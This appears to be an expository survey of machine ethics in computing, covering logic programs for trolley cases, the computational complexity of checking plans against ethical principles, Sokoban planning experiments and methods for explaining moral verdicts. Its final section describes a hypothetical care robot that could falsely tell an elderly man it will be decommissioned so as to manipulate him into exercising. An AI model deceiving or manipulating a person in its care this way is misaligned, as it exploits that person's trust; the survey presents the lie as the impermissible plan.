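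If the agent throws the switch, the trolley moves to the side track and hits the one person at time 4. The switch has already prevented the crash with the five, so the death does not help save them. If the agent pushes the onlooker onto section 2 of the main track, the trolley hits the onlooker at time 2, and that crash prevents the later one with the five. The push therefore violates one of the rules for double effect, which says that one bad event must not prevent another. The program permits the switch and forbids the push without using any label for intentional killing.

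Modeling the moving trolley takes considerably more work than describing the outcomes directly, which requires little more than two effects and the number of people in each group. The printed listing for the moving trolley has 22 statements about the initial situation, the size of the groups, and the preconditions, effects and priorities of events, in addition to the ethical rules and the general rules about time and causation. But the same description covers both the switch and the footbridge, and a designer can create a new case by changing a few facts. When Berreby and colleagues swapped the numbers of people on the two tracks, the program correctly classified using the switch as impermissible.

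More detail also leaves more room for mistakes. A crash is supposed to override the trolley's running event, so that the trolley stops when it hits the onlooker. But the printed priority rule uses "run(B)" for the running event, while the rest of the listing uses "run(train, B)". With the rule as printed, the trolley would hit the onlooker, carry on and kill the five as well. The published output shows the correct behaviour, so this is probably another slip in preparing the paper, like the wrong name in the rules for the medical case.

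A detailed model also doesn't settle which actions are bad in themselves. A designer could describe a shooting in the same way, as a finger moving a trigger, which releases a bullet, which kills someone. Pulling the trigger would then be as neutral as pulling the lever, and the first condition of double effect would no longer rule out shooting people. Designers therefore have to decide where an action ends and its consequences begin, which is partly a moral decision.

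The NESS program cannot yet replace the older causal rules in trolley cases, because the benefit of throwing the switch is preventing a crash, and Sarmiento and colleagues leave a definition of prevention to future work. Berreby and colleagues' program defines prevention, but it allows only one automatic event at each time step, so it cannot represent two factories polluting a lake at once.

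## The cost of checking whether a plan is permissible

The trolley programs evaluate one decision at a time, but a robot that delivers medicine or clears a room follows a plan, which is a sequence of actions. Planners, the programs that produce plans, normally search for any plan that reaches the goal, or for an optimal one. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) define when a plan is permissible under six ethical principles and prove how hard it can be to check a plan against each principle. A journal version followed in 2020.

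Applying a principle to each action separately would misjudge many plans. Suppose a robot has to cut the power to a house for an hour to replace a cable that would otherwise start a fire. Cutting the power makes things worse for the residents, so a utilitarian test of that action alone would forbid it. Separate tests can also be too lenient. A cleaning robot might pour bleach into a bucket and later add an acidic cleaner. Neither liquid does harm in a bucket by itself, but together they release chlorine gas.

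### The switch case as a planning task

A planning task consists of variables, actions, an initial state and a goal. A fact gives one variable a value, such as lever=right, and a state gives every variable a value. Actions can have preconditions, and their effects can depend on the current state. Outside events happen at fixed times, whatever the agent does, if their preconditions hold. In simplified notation, this is the switch case, where "men" stands for the five people on the main track:

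```
variables   man: alive, dead             men: alive, dead
            trolley: start, left, right  lever: left, right
initially   man=alive, men=alive, trolley=start, lever=right
goal        men=alive
pull        if lever=right then lever:=left
            if lever=left then lever:=right
advance     (outside event at times 1 and 2)
            if trolley=start and lever=right then trolley:=right
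            if trolley=start and lever=left then trolley:=left
            if trolley=right then men:=dead
            if trolley=left then man:=dead
utilities   man=alive: 1     man=dead: -1
            men=alive: 5     men=dead: -5     all others: 0
```

If the bystander pulls the lever at time 0, the trolley enters the left track at time 1 and kills the man at time 2. If the bystander does nothing, the trolley enters the right track and kills the five people.

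The designer assigns a utility to every fact and to each of the agent's actions, with a negative utility marking something as bad. The utility of a state is the sum of the utilities of its facts, so pulling the lever leads to a state with utility 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing leads to one with utility 1 − 5 = −4. Lindner and colleagues deliberately allow an action's utility to differ from the utilities of its effects, because deontology judges an action by its nature and not by its results.

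Their footbridge model is shorter. Pushing changes the man from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track", and if he is still on the bridge at time 1, the trolley kills the five. The final utilities are again 4 and −4. The main moral difference is that the designer gives pushing a utility of −1 and pulling the lever a utility of 0.

### Six definitions of a permissible plan

A plan is permissible under each principle if it meets these conditions:

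- **Deontology:** No action in the plan has a negative utility.
- **Utilitarianism:** No other sequence of actions leads to a final state with a higher utility.
- **Do-no-harm:** Every bad fact in the final state would still be there if the agent skipped any selection of the plan's actions.
- **Asimovian principle:** Every bad fact in the final state would still be there whatever the agent did. The name refers to Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which also forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction.
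- **Do-no-instrumental-harm:** No bad fact in the final state is a means to one of the agent's goals.
- **Double effect:** The plan satisfies deontology and do-no-instrumental-harm, at least one goal is good, no goal is bad, and the final state has a positive utility.

The table shows what these definitions permit in the two trolley cases.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Do nothing at the switch | Push the man | Do nothing on the footbridge |
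|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Utilitarianism | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Do-no-harm | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Asimovian principle | No | No | No | No |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Double effect | Yes | No | No | No |

The Asimovian principle forbids both pulling the lever, which kills the one man, and doing nothing, which lets the five die, because each option leads to harm that the agent could have avoided. The principle applies to each harm separately, so it makes no difference that pulling the lever leads to fewer deaths.

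The result in the last row is stranger. Doing nothing ends in a state with a utility of −4 and so fails the last condition, but most defenders of double effect would say that a person may refuse to push the man. Lindner and colleagues do not discuss this result. Strictly speaking, doing nothing is not a plan in their sense, because it does not reach the goal. A robot that used their definition of permissibility to choose between acting and waiting would need an exception for waiting.

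The utilitarian definition compares the plan's final state with all "reachable" states. At time 1, all six people are still alive, which gives a utility of 6, so no option would be permissible if the comparison included that state. The published verdicts therefore depend on comparing the final state only with states in which all the outside events have already happened.

Do-no-harm considers every selection of skipped actions because comparing the plan only with doing nothing can miss harm. For example, a plan might heal an injured person and then injure them again in the same way. The person ends up no worse off than if the agent had done nothing, but would have stayed healed if the agent had skipped only the second action. Considering every selection extends the but-for test from single actions to combinations, so it also detects harm when two actions in the same plan would each have been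 sufficient to cause it. It does not detect the harm in the polluted lake case if the other factory's start is an outside event. The village would lose its water whatever the medicine factory skipped, so do-no-harm permits the medicine factory to start.

Only the final state matters under this definition, so it permits harm that the agent later repairs. That is reasonable for a surgeon who cuts and then stitches, but it would also permit a robot to lock someone in a room if it let them out before the plan ended. Lindner and colleagues suggest that designers who object to this can add a fact that becomes true when harm occurs and stays true from then on.

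### When a harm counts as a means

To find out whether a bad fact is a means to a goal, the program removes that fact from the effects of some of the plan's actions and simulates the plan again. If the plan no longer reaches the goal, the bad fact was a means. The simulation skips actions that have become impossible, because otherwise most of the altered plans could not run.

In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2018) explain why they don't simply trace which actions depend on which facts. In their example, a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob first and Alice second. Under an earlier definition by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, Bob's wish for tea is a means to Alice's having tea, because it is a precondition of serving Bob, which happens before Alice is served. But if the program deletes Bob's wish, Alice still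 gets her tea and only Bob goes without.

The program has to try every combination of deletions, because deleting one effect, or every occurrence of an effect, may leave the outcome unchanged. If a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle, the room becomes dark only when the program deletes both effects. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, the light ends up as it began, and deleting both presses does not change that, but deleting one does.

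The footbridge verdict depends on how the designer describes the harm, as it did in Saptawijaya and Pereira's counterfactual test. In the published model, "dead on the track" is a single value, so deleting the death also puts the man back on the bridge, and the trolley kills the five. If the designer instead uses separate variables for the man's position and whether he is alive, and marks only his death as bad, the death becomes a side effect and the do-no-instrumental-harm principle permits the push. Double effect then forbids it only because the designer has labelled pushing as bad.

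Do-no-instrumental-harm can forbid a plan that do-no-harm permits, even though it rules out only some harms. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an action makes two facts true, one neutral and one harmful. An outside event then achieves the goal if both facts are true or both are false, and makes the harmful fact true in any case. Do-no-harm permits the plan because skipping the action would not prevent the harm. But if only the harmful effect is deleted, the two facts differ and the goal fails. The harm therefore counts as a means, and do-no-instrumental-harm forbids the plan, although the agent could have reached the goal without acting.

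### Checking every way of leaving something out

Deontology is the easiest principle to check. The program reads the utility of each action and rejects the plan if any utility is negative, so the check takes time proportional to the plan's length.

For do-no-harm, the program may have to simulate every subplan, meaning every version of the plan made by keeping or skipping each action. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ subplans, including the full plan and the empty one, so a plan with 20 actions has 1,048,576. Given a subplan that avoids the harm, one simulation confirms that the plan is impermissible. This short proof of impermissibility places the problem of checking permissibility in co-NP, but no comparably short proof that a plan is permissible is known in general.

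Lindner and colleagues show that do-no-harm is also co-NP-complete. They use 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a formula true, where the formula is a list of clauses and each clause joins three conditions with "or". From any such formula they build a plan with these steps:

1. For each variable of the formula, one action makes the variable true. If the agent skips it, the variable stays false.
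2. For each clause, one action records the clause as satisfied if the current values make it true.
3. Action G achieves the goal. If all the clauses are satisfied, it also makes a further fact true, which one can think of as "everyone is safe".
4. Action B makes "everyone is safe" false again.

The only bad fact is that "everyone is safe" is false, and it holds when the full plan ends. To avoid this harm, the agent must skip B and choose which variable actions to skip so that every clause is satisfied. This is possible exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. Any fast method for checking do-no-harm would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

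Testing one omission at a time is not enough. Take a formula with the clauses "x or y" and "not x or not y", limited to two conditions each to keep the example short. The full plan makes both variables true, so the second clause fails. Skipping only B does not help, because G still fails to make anyone safe. Skipping only the action for x lets G succeed, but B then undoes the result. The harm disappears only if the agent skips both B and the action for x.

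In both the workshop and conference versions of the proof, G makes the safety variable false. This is a misprint, because G has to make it true. With the printed value, nobody would ever be safe, no subplan could avoid the harm, and every plan built this way would be permissible whether or not the formula had a solution. The proof works once the value is corrected. In the last line, impermissibility should also be described as NP-hard, not co-NP-hard.

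Do-no-instrumental-harm is co-NP-complete by a similar argument, in which the program deletes effects instead of skipping actions. Double effect is also co-NP-complete. It is no harder to check because its other conditions are quick to check. To prove that it is no easier, Lindner and colleagues give the goal a utility of 2, so that the plan passes the other conditions and the verdict depends only on whether the harm is a means.

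In practice, these two principles often take much less computation to check than do-no-harm. The number of combinations depends on how many actions produce the same bad fact, not on the plan's length. If only one action in a 20-step plan can kill a certain person, the program needs only one deletion to test whether that death is a means. The worst case arises only when a plan produces the same harm repeatedly, with different consequences each time.

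### Searching through every alternative

Checking a plan against utilitarianism or the Asimovian principle is PSPACE-complete, and so is believed to be harder still. To approve a plan, the program must rule out better alternatives, which may have nothing in common with it. A task with 20 true-or-false variables has up to 1,048,576 states, and a route to the best one may pass through a large share of them. The program still needs only modest memory, because it can explore a route while storing just the current state and a step counter.

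The proof for utilitarianism takes any ordinary planning problem and adds two actions, each worth one point. The first is always possible, while the second is possible only once the original goal has been reached. Nothing else has any value. A plan consisting of only the first action scores one point, which is the maximum unless the agent can also reach the original goal and score two. This plan is therefore permissible exactly when the original problem has no solution, so judging a plan with a single action can be as hard as solving any planning problem.

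For the Asimovian principle, the program uses a planner to check, for each bad fact in the final state, whether any sequence of actions would avoid it. The hardness proof treats failure to reach some goal as a harm. Doing nothing is then permissible if the goal already holds or if no plan can reach it. One sentence of the published proof reverses this condition, but the next steps state it correctly.

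| Principle | What the program has to examine | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | The label of each action | Polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm | Every selection of skipped actions | co-NP-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Every selection of deleted harmful effects | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The same selections, plus four quick conditions | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | Every final state that the agent could reach | PSPACE-complete |
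| Asimovian principle | Every sequence of actions that might avoid a harm | PSPACE-complete |

Utilitarianism is harder to check than double effect because it compares the plan with everything else the agent could do. Double effect also requires information about causes and intentions, but it mostly concerns the plan itself. Its only condition on total utility is that the plan's final utility be positive, which can be checked with one addition. A version of utilitarianism that accepted any plan with a good enough result would be as easy to check as this condition.

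The difficulty also depends on how the designer presents the alternatives. Act utilitarianism was easy to apply to the three medical treatments because the designer had listed them, so the program only had to compare three totals. In a planning task, the designer lists individual actions and the program has to consider sequences of them. Ten actions that are always available can form 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps.

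### Why deontology looks cheap

Deontological checks take little computing time here because the designer has already made the moral judgments. The program rejects pushing a man off a bridge because somebody gave that action a utility of −1, and it does not represent why pushing him is worse than pulling a lever. The table therefore does not by itself show that designers who worry about computing time should build deontological robots.

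In the formulas in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), deontology requires that no action in the plan is Bad, and do-no-harm requires that the plan has not Caused any Bad fact. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes such tests as model checking, in which a program evaluates a formula on a given plan. Both formulas are short, but the program can look up whether something is Bad, while it has to compute whether the plan Caused it.

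All six principles rely on some labels that are supplied in advance. Utilitarianism needs a utility for every relevant fact, which may be harder to justify than a list of forbidden actions, and a utilitarian program still has to work out which facts each plan would bring about. The deontological program can decide whether a plan is permissible from the labels alone.

Many duties are also too complex to capture by giving each action a fixed label. Telling a visitor that the office is closed is a lie only if the speaker believes it is open. If whether an action is wrong depends on ten true-or-false circumstances, the designer may need to consider 1,024 combinations, or write rules that derive the label. Those rules could be quick to evaluate, as in the Robin Hood program. But if the duty is "do not use a death as a means", the program needs the same test as do-no-instrumental-harm, and checking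 a plan against deontology becomes co-NP-complete too. A universal-law test would require a proof about what happens when everyone follows the maxim.

The low computation time also applies only to checking a finished plan. To generate a plan that satisfies deontology, a designer can delete the forbidden actions and run an ordinary planner on the rest. Deleting the actions adds almost no computation, but ordinary planning is itself PSPACE-complete.

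### Generating permissible plans in Sokoban

*Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project at the University of Freiburg, measured how long a planner takes to find plans that satisfy the do-no-harm principle. It used the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added a cat, which dies if the player or a crate moves onto its square, and a train that crosses the board at set times and crashes if a crate is on the track.

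The simplest method ran an ordinary search and checked each plan that reached the goal. Another also checked unfinished plans and steered the search away from avoidable harm. Both stopped a check as soon as they found a subplan that avoided a harm. The table shows how long the methods took when the search used a standard estimate of the remaining distance to the goal.

| Puzzle | Steps in cheapest plan | Steps in permissible plan | Ordinary search, no moral check | Check finished plans only | Check unfinished plans too |
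|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.006 s | 0.010 s | 0.015 s |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 0.001 s | 0.040 s | 0.679 s |
| 3 | 5 | 22 | 0.003 s | 0.629 s | 0.254 s |
| 4 | 5 | 22 | 0.003 s | 809 s | Over 3,600 s |

Puzzles 3 and 4 both require 22 steps to spare the cat, but puzzle 4 took over a thousand times as long when the planner checked only finished plans. The permissible plan for puzzle 3 ends without any harm, so there is nothing to check. Puzzle 4 has a train crash at time 1 that the player cannot prevent, and the planner has to simulate all 4,194,304 subplans to confirm that the player did not cause it. Puzzle 2 also has an unavoidable crash, but its nine-step plan has only 512 subplans.

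Rejecting impermissible plans was easy by comparison. In puzzle 4, the search generated more than 5,600 plans before it found a permissible one. The check began with the empty subplan, in which the player does nothing and the cat survives, so it could reject most of these plans almost immediately. This matches the theory, because a harmful plan has a short disproof, while there may be no short proof that a plan is permissible.

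If most of the 809 seconds went into checking the final plan, a 30-step plan would take more than two days at the same speed. Doubling the computer's speed would allow only one more step in the same time. Benninger also tried guiding the search by counting bad facts, regardless of who had caused them. This solved puzzle 4 in 775 seconds, only slightly faster, because the final plan still needed the full check.

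A smaller puzzle shows a problem with the definition itself. Two crates stand side by side, with the first on the railway track. The player walks past the first crate and pushes the second onto the goal, and the train then hits the first. If the player skips the first of the plan's three steps and carries out the other two, the player stops one square earlier and happens to push the first crate out of the train's way. Because this subplan avoids the crash, do-no-harm forbids the original plan, even though the crash would also have happened if the player had done nothing.

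Benninger accepts this verdict, and the planner finds a five-step plan that clears the track before using that crate for the goal. Clearing the track is better, but it is hard to see how the original plan caused the crash. The definition turns a ban on causing harm into a duty to prevent it, and that duty exists only because the remaining steps happen to save the train.

The verdict also depends on how the designer writes the moves. If each move names its squares, as in "move right from square 2 to square 3", the later moves become impossible when the player skips the first, and the original plan passes. If the move is just "move right", the plan fails. Benninger prefers the more general version, but with it, preparing this small puzzle for the search took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07. The timed experiments therefore used moves that name their squares, and their checks may have missed some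 subplans that avoid harm.

### Blame when other agents also act

In Sokoban, the train runs on a fixed timetable, but *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) considers plans whose results depend on other agents' choices. Values are written in linear temporal logic, which can express that something holds at every step or from some point onwards. The agents share a ranking of these values and use it to compare outcomes lexicographically, as in the fugitive example.

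The main example is a childcare robot called Rob, who distributes toys to Adam and Beth. The most important value is that each child has a toy at the end. The second is a ban on taking toys from others, which applies at every step, and the third is equality between the children at the end. If Rob has only one toy, he should give it to one of the children. If equality ranked first and having a toy ranked third, Rob should keep the toy, because two children with no toys are equal.

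A joint plan specifies what every agent does. Comparing two joint plans takes polynomial time, because the program only has to simulate both and check which values each satisfies. Deciding whether a better joint plan exists is PSPACE-complete, for much the same reason as under utilitarianism.

When Rob controls only his own actions, a plan has many possible outcomes. Comparing plans by their worst outcomes does not help if he starts with all the toys, because whatever he does, Adam could block his attempts to hand them out while Beth took them in ways that violated as many values as possible. Comparing the best outcomes can be equally uninformative. If a bin needs emptying, the best outcome of doing nothing is that somebody else empties it.

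Grandi and colleagues therefore define two forms of blame that an agent can anticipate:

- An agent is **passively blameworthy** for violating a value if the others might act in such a way that the value is violated, although a different plan by the agent would have satisfied it.
- An agent is **actively blameworthy** if its plan makes the violation certain whatever the others do, although some joint plan would have satisfied the value.

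An agent that leaves the bin full is passively blameworthy but not actively so, because someone else could still empty it. An agent that empties it avoids both forms of blame. If Rob takes a toy from a child, he is blameworthy in both senses, because nobody else can undo the violation. If he doesn't, he avoids blame even if Beth takes one.

Judging plans by blame gives sensible answers where comparing the best or worst outcomes gives none, but it is no easier to compute. Deciding whether an individual plan would make an agent blameworthy for violating a given value is PSPACE-complete for both forms of blame, as is comparing two individual plans by their best or worst outcomes. A program that checks do-no-harm only removes steps from one plan and keeps the outside events fixed, whereas one that assesses blame has to search through what the other agents might do and, for passive blame, through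 entirely different plans for the agent itself.

Grandi and colleagues assume that the agents share the same values, know the current state and can predict exactly what any combination of actions will do. They present no experiments, so it is unclear how long typical cases would take to check. The toy example suggests that passive blame may be too broad, because it treats all possible behaviour by others as equally relevant. An agent could be blameworthy for leaving the bin full even if a colleague empties it every evening.

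### Plans with uncertain results

Probabilities could help with that problem, but they also complicate the moral theory. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. Hypothetical retrospection checks, for each possible outcome, whether the company would have reason to regret its decision, given what it knew at the time. The company may regret making the beauty product because it missed the chance to save lives, but it would have no such regret about researching a drug that failed, because it accepted that risk when it decided. The procedure therefore favours the research.

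Researchers have begun to apply this kind of reasoning to sequences of actions and to consider objections to the same outcome under several moral theories. The agent then doesn't have to measure a broken promise and a lost life in the same unit, but it still needs a way to decide when different plans are objectionable under different theories. It also needs more than a fixed list of steps, because the best next action may depend on how earlier chance events turned out.

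The number of possible outcomes doubles with each independent two-way event, so a plan with ten such events has 1,024. If the agent compared every outcome of one such plan with every outcome of another, it would make 1,048,576 comparisons for each moral theory. Some of the earlier definitions would also need revision. For example, do-no-harm depends only on whether the harm would still occur if a step were skipped, so it is unclear whether a plan is impermissible when skipping a step would reduce the risk of a death from 3% to 2%.

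## The cost of giving reasons for a judgment

When a program judges an action or a plan, the people affected may ask for a justification. Researchers use "justification" for three things. A derivation is the chain of facts and rules that leads to the verdict. A minimal sufficient set guarantees the verdict and contains no unnecessary facts. A moral reason is a consideration that a person would accept as a ground for acting.

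Suppose a care robot decides not to wake a patient for a routine dose of medicine. The derivation of that decision may use dozens of rules, while a minimal set of facts sufficient for it may contain only that the patient is asleep and that the dose can wait. The patient's family would probably want to hear that sleep helps the patient recover, but that fact may not be in the program. A program can compute derivations and minimal sets from the formulas it already uses, although finding a minimal set can take much longer than reaching the verdict. Whether the result is also a moral reason depends on what the designer put into the model.

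### Reasons for leaving the lever alone

*Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney, 2019) adds explanations to HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library for moral judgment in robots and other agents. Its example is a trolley case with one person on each track. The trolley is heading for person 1, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it towards person 2.

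HERA describes a situation with a causal agency model, which lists the available actions, their possible consequences, equations that determine which consequences occur, the agent's intentions and the utility of each fact:

```
actions       a1: pull the lever      a2: refrain
consequences  d1: person 1 dies       d2: person 2 dies
equations     d1 := not a1            d2 := a1
intentions    a1: {a1, not d1}        a2: {a2}
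utilities     a1, a2: 0    d1, d2: -1    not d1, not d2: 1
options       either a1 or a2, but not both
```

A fact is Good if its utility is positive, Bad if it is negative and Neutral if it is zero. The printed definition of Bad has the sign reversed. Read literally, it would make the do-no-harm principle forbid pulling the lever because pulling saves person 1.

Causes(p, q) means that p and q both hold and that p is a but-for cause of q. The do-no-harm principle permits an action a if the following holds for every consequence c, where c can be an event or its absence:

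Bad(c) → ¬Causes(a, c)

The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". Pulling the lever fails this test because it causes the death of person 2. Refraining passes because a2 does not appear in any equation and so causes nothing.

To explain a verdict, HERA looks for sufficient and necessary reasons. A sufficient reason, which logicians call a prime implicant, is a minimal combination of conditions that makes the formula true whatever else holds. A necessary reason, called a prime implicate, is a minimal condition (possibly several alternatives joined by "or") that must hold if the formula is true.

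For refraining, the formula contains one requirement for each death and one for each survival. Two of the four hold automatically, since person 2 does not die, person 1 does not survive, and nothing can cause what does not happen. The other two are:

(¬Bad(d1) or ¬Causes(a2, d1)) and (¬Bad(¬d2) or ¬Causes(a2, ¬d2))

A sufficient reason takes one condition from each bracket, so there are four:

| Sufficient reason for permitting refraining | In English | True here? |
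|---|---|---|
| ¬Causes(a2, d1) and ¬Causes(a2, ¬d2) | Refraining causes neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival | Yes |
| ¬Causes(a2, d1) and ¬Bad(¬d2) | Refraining does not cause person 1's death, and person 2's survival is not bad | Yes |
| ¬Bad(d1) and ¬Causes(a2, ¬d2) | Person 1's death is not bad, and refraining does not cause person 2's survival | No |
| ¬Bad(d1) and ¬Bad(¬d2) | Neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival is bad | No |

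The paper misprints one condition in each of the last two rows. HERA gives only reasons that are true in the situation, so it would give the first two.

The necessary reasons are the two brackets. HERA shortens the first to the condition that refraining must not cause person 1's death, because this death is in fact bad. The second is that person 2's survival must not be both bad and caused by refraining. Necessary reasons help users find out what would have changed the verdict.

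Few people would mention that person 2's survival is not bad. HERA therefore also searches for necessary reasons that are part of a sufficient reason, an idea Lindner and Möllney adapt from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes. The only reason that passes this test gives the natural answer, that refraining is permissible because it does not cause person 1's death.

This method fails if pulling the lever kills both people. Each death is then a sufficient reason for forbidding the action. A necessary reason has to mention both deaths, as in "pulling causes the first death or pulling causes the second", because removing only one of them would not change the verdict. No necessary reason is part of a sufficient one, so HERA cannot produce a short answer, whereas a person would reply that pulling the lever kills two people. The same problem, overdetermination, made the but-for test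 fail in the case of the polluted lake.

### Why an explanation can take minutes

Lindner and Möllney report that HERA explains refraining very quickly under the do-no-harm principle, but takes several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer under the principle of double effect. The program first lists every combination of values that satisfies the principle, using a SAT solver, which searches for values that make a formula true. It discards impossible combinations, such as those in which the same fact is both good and bad. It then removes conditions from each remaining combination as long as the rest still guarantee the verdict.

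Even do-no-harm can produce a very long list of reasons. If there are ten people on the side track instead of one, and the bystander refrains, the formula has eleven brackets like the two above. Each bracket is true for three of the four combinations of its conditions, so 3¹¹ = 177,147 combinations satisfy the formula. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 sufficient reasons, of which 1,024 are true in the situation. All 1,024 include the fact that refraining does not cause person 1's death. They differ only in whether, for each of the ten survivors, they add that the survival is not bad or that refraining does not cause it.

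Each of these sufficient reasons has eleven parts, so a minimal reason can still be long. There are only eleven necessary reasons. The counts are reversed for a forbidden action. An action that kills eleven people has eleven sufficient reasons against it and 2,048 necessary ones.

Listing every reason is rarely useful, and finding one can be much easier. A program can start from all the facts of the case and remove them one at a time, keeping only those it needs for the verdict. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) notes that this takes linear time for formulas in conjunctive normal form, where "or" joins the alternatives within each group and "and" joins the groups. The do-no-harm principle has this form. Lindner and Möllney suggest using such special forms to speed up HERA.

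For formulas in general, even checking a proposed reason is hard. *A Logical Study of Partial Entailment* (2014) reports that recognising a prime implicant is DP-complete. Each problem in DP combines an NP question with a co-NP question. Here, the co-NP question is whether the facts guarantee the verdict, which one counterexample would refute. The NP question is whether every fact is needed, which the program can prove by giving, for each fact, a situation where the other facts hold but the verdict is different.

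A more expressive logic can make this even harder. *Prime Implicates and Prime Implicants* (Bienvenu, 2014) extends the definitions to the modal logic K, which adds operators for necessity and possibility and underlies many logics of obligation. Recognising a prime implicate in K is PSPACE-complete.

Users will often want the shortest reason, which is harder to find than a minimal one. In *Explainability via Short Formulas*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2022) study the smallest formula that explains why another formula is true or false in a given situation. They prove that deciding whether an explanation of at most a given size exists is Σ2p-complete. The problem has the form typical of that class, since it involves deciding whether some small set of facts fixes the verdict however the remaining facts turn out. If the formula being explained is true and in conjunctive normal form, the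 problem is only NP-complete.

Jaakkola and colleagues also wrote the search as an answer set program. They tested it on networks in which every point must either be selected or have a selected neighbour. The program found explanations for why a selection was acceptable in networks of 100 to 550 points, but could find explanations for why one was unacceptable only in networks of 10 to 50 points. Running times tended to grow exponentially in both cases. They also tested the program on the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none threatens another. When a placement failed, the program's explanation was a single misplaced queen or a pair of queens that threatened each other, which is what a human would point out.

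The time needed to compute reasons also depends on how a designer writes the principle. For a decision tree, *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives an algorithm that finds all shortest necessary reasons in time proportional to the tree's size times the number of leaves that give a different verdict. However, a tree can be far larger than an equivalent formula.

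A designer might instead want to explain a whole principle by finding the shortest formula equivalent to it. Earlier work had shown that this problem is Σ2p-complete under reductions that may query it several times, and Jaakkola and colleagues described the stricter case, which allows only a single query, as open. *Propositional formula minimization is Σ2p-complete under many-one reductions* (2026) proves completeness in that case.

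### Tracing an answer set back to its facts

An ASP program can justify a verdict by retracing the rules that produced it. *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (Pontelli, Son and Elkhatib, 2008) defines an "off-line justification", a graph that explains why a statement is true or false in a finished answer set. The graph links each statement to the statements that settle its truth. A branch usually ends at a fact, at a statement that no rule derives, or at an assumption.

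Take the six-line program about lying, with the added fact that the lie prevents a murder. Written as indented lists, the justifications for the two permissible actions are:

```
permissible(lie): true
    action(lie): true, a fact
    impermissible(lie): false
        excused(lie): true
            prevents(lie, murder): true, a fact

permissible(truth): true
    action(truth): true, a fact
    impermissible(truth): false
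        deceives(truth): false, no rule derives it
```

The second list shows a weakness in the specification. The verdict did not depend on whether the truth would lead the murderer to the victim.

Pontelli and colleagues prove that every true or false statement in an answer set has an off-line justification, and that a program can find each step in polynomial time. If a logic program has circular negation, however, some justifications end in assumptions. With the rules "p if not q" and "q if not p", the answer set that contains p depends on assuming that q is false. If p and q stand for two ways out of a dilemma, the justification describes the solver's choice but contains no moral reason for preferring it.

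*An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) surveys 15 methods for explaining answer set programs. In its example program, the owner sells an old donkey that has not become a musician, and any donkey that the owner keeps becomes a musician. The system s(CASP) works backwards from a question, without first grounding the whole program, and prints the result in English. Its explanation for the sale is that the donkey is old and that there is no evidence that it is a musician. The second reason is in turn based on the assumption that the donkey is sold. The explanation is correct but circular, since it justifies the sale partly by assuming it.

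Another system, xclingo, lets a designer attach a sentence to each rule, so that users see ordinary language instead of code. It is based on the support graphs that Cabalar and Muñiz (2023) define in *Model Explanation via Support Graphs*. These graphs connect a true statement to the other true statements in the rule that derived it, and leave out the "not" conditions. Omitting them can remove the most important part of a moral explanation. In the lying example, the support graph for permissible(lie) contains only action(lie), so the explanation would be that lying is permissible because it is an action. The excuse is missing because it works through "not impermissible(lie)". To show users the excuse, a designer would have to write a rule that permits excused actions directly.

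Cabalar and Muñiz also show how many derivations a single verdict can have. In their example, a captain and two riflemen stand on each of n hills in a row. Both riflemen fire when their captain signals, and the next captain signals on hearing either shot. The riflemen on the last hill are aiming at a prisoner. There is one answer set, in which all the riflemen fire and the prisoner dies, but it has 2ⁿ explanations, because on each hill either rifleman's shot can explain what happens next. They therefore turn the search for explanations into another answer set program, so a user can ask for one explanation, several, or those that best meet a stated preference.

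Newer tools are designed to keep explanations small. *Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (2023) describes xASP2, which finds a minimal set of statements that it has to assume false, then derives everything else from these assumptions and the facts. Its developers tested it on a commercial program that should have had one answer set but had two. UCOREXPLAIN (2024) adds a rule that contradicts the conclusion being explained, then looks for a small set of rules that produces the contradiction.

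Eiter and colleagues find important gaps in these tools. Most of them reconstruct the reasoning after the solver has finished, which can be slow for large or difficult problems. No method is designed specifically to explain why an answer set is the best one, although a user can ask instead why no better answer set exists. This matters for utilitarian programs, where "Why Gamma?" means "Why does no other treatment have a higher total?" They also cite recent experiments in which grouping details helped people understand an explanation, and leaving details out reduced the effort it took.

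### Comparing a plan with an alternative

People who ask "why?" often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one outcome rather than another. In one variant of the donkey program, donkeys over 21 may not become musicians. If the owner of a 25-year-old donkey asks why it is sold instead of becoming a musician, the contrastive explanation is the age limit, because the donkey could have become a musician without it. This explanation is more useful than a full derivation of the sale.

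*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* applies the idea to a robot that cares for an elderly man called Frank. The robot's goal is to get Frank to exercise. It can beg him, or exploit his affection for it by falsely telling him that it will be decommissioned if he does not stay healthy. The designer labels lying as bad and begging as neutral.

If the robot plans to lie to Frank, a human supervisor can ask why it does not beg instead. The system then changes the planning task to require begging, runs the planner again, and checks both plans under a principle that the supervisor chooses. Under deontology, its explanation is that the original plan is impermissible because lying is bad, and that the alternative is permissible because begging is not bad.

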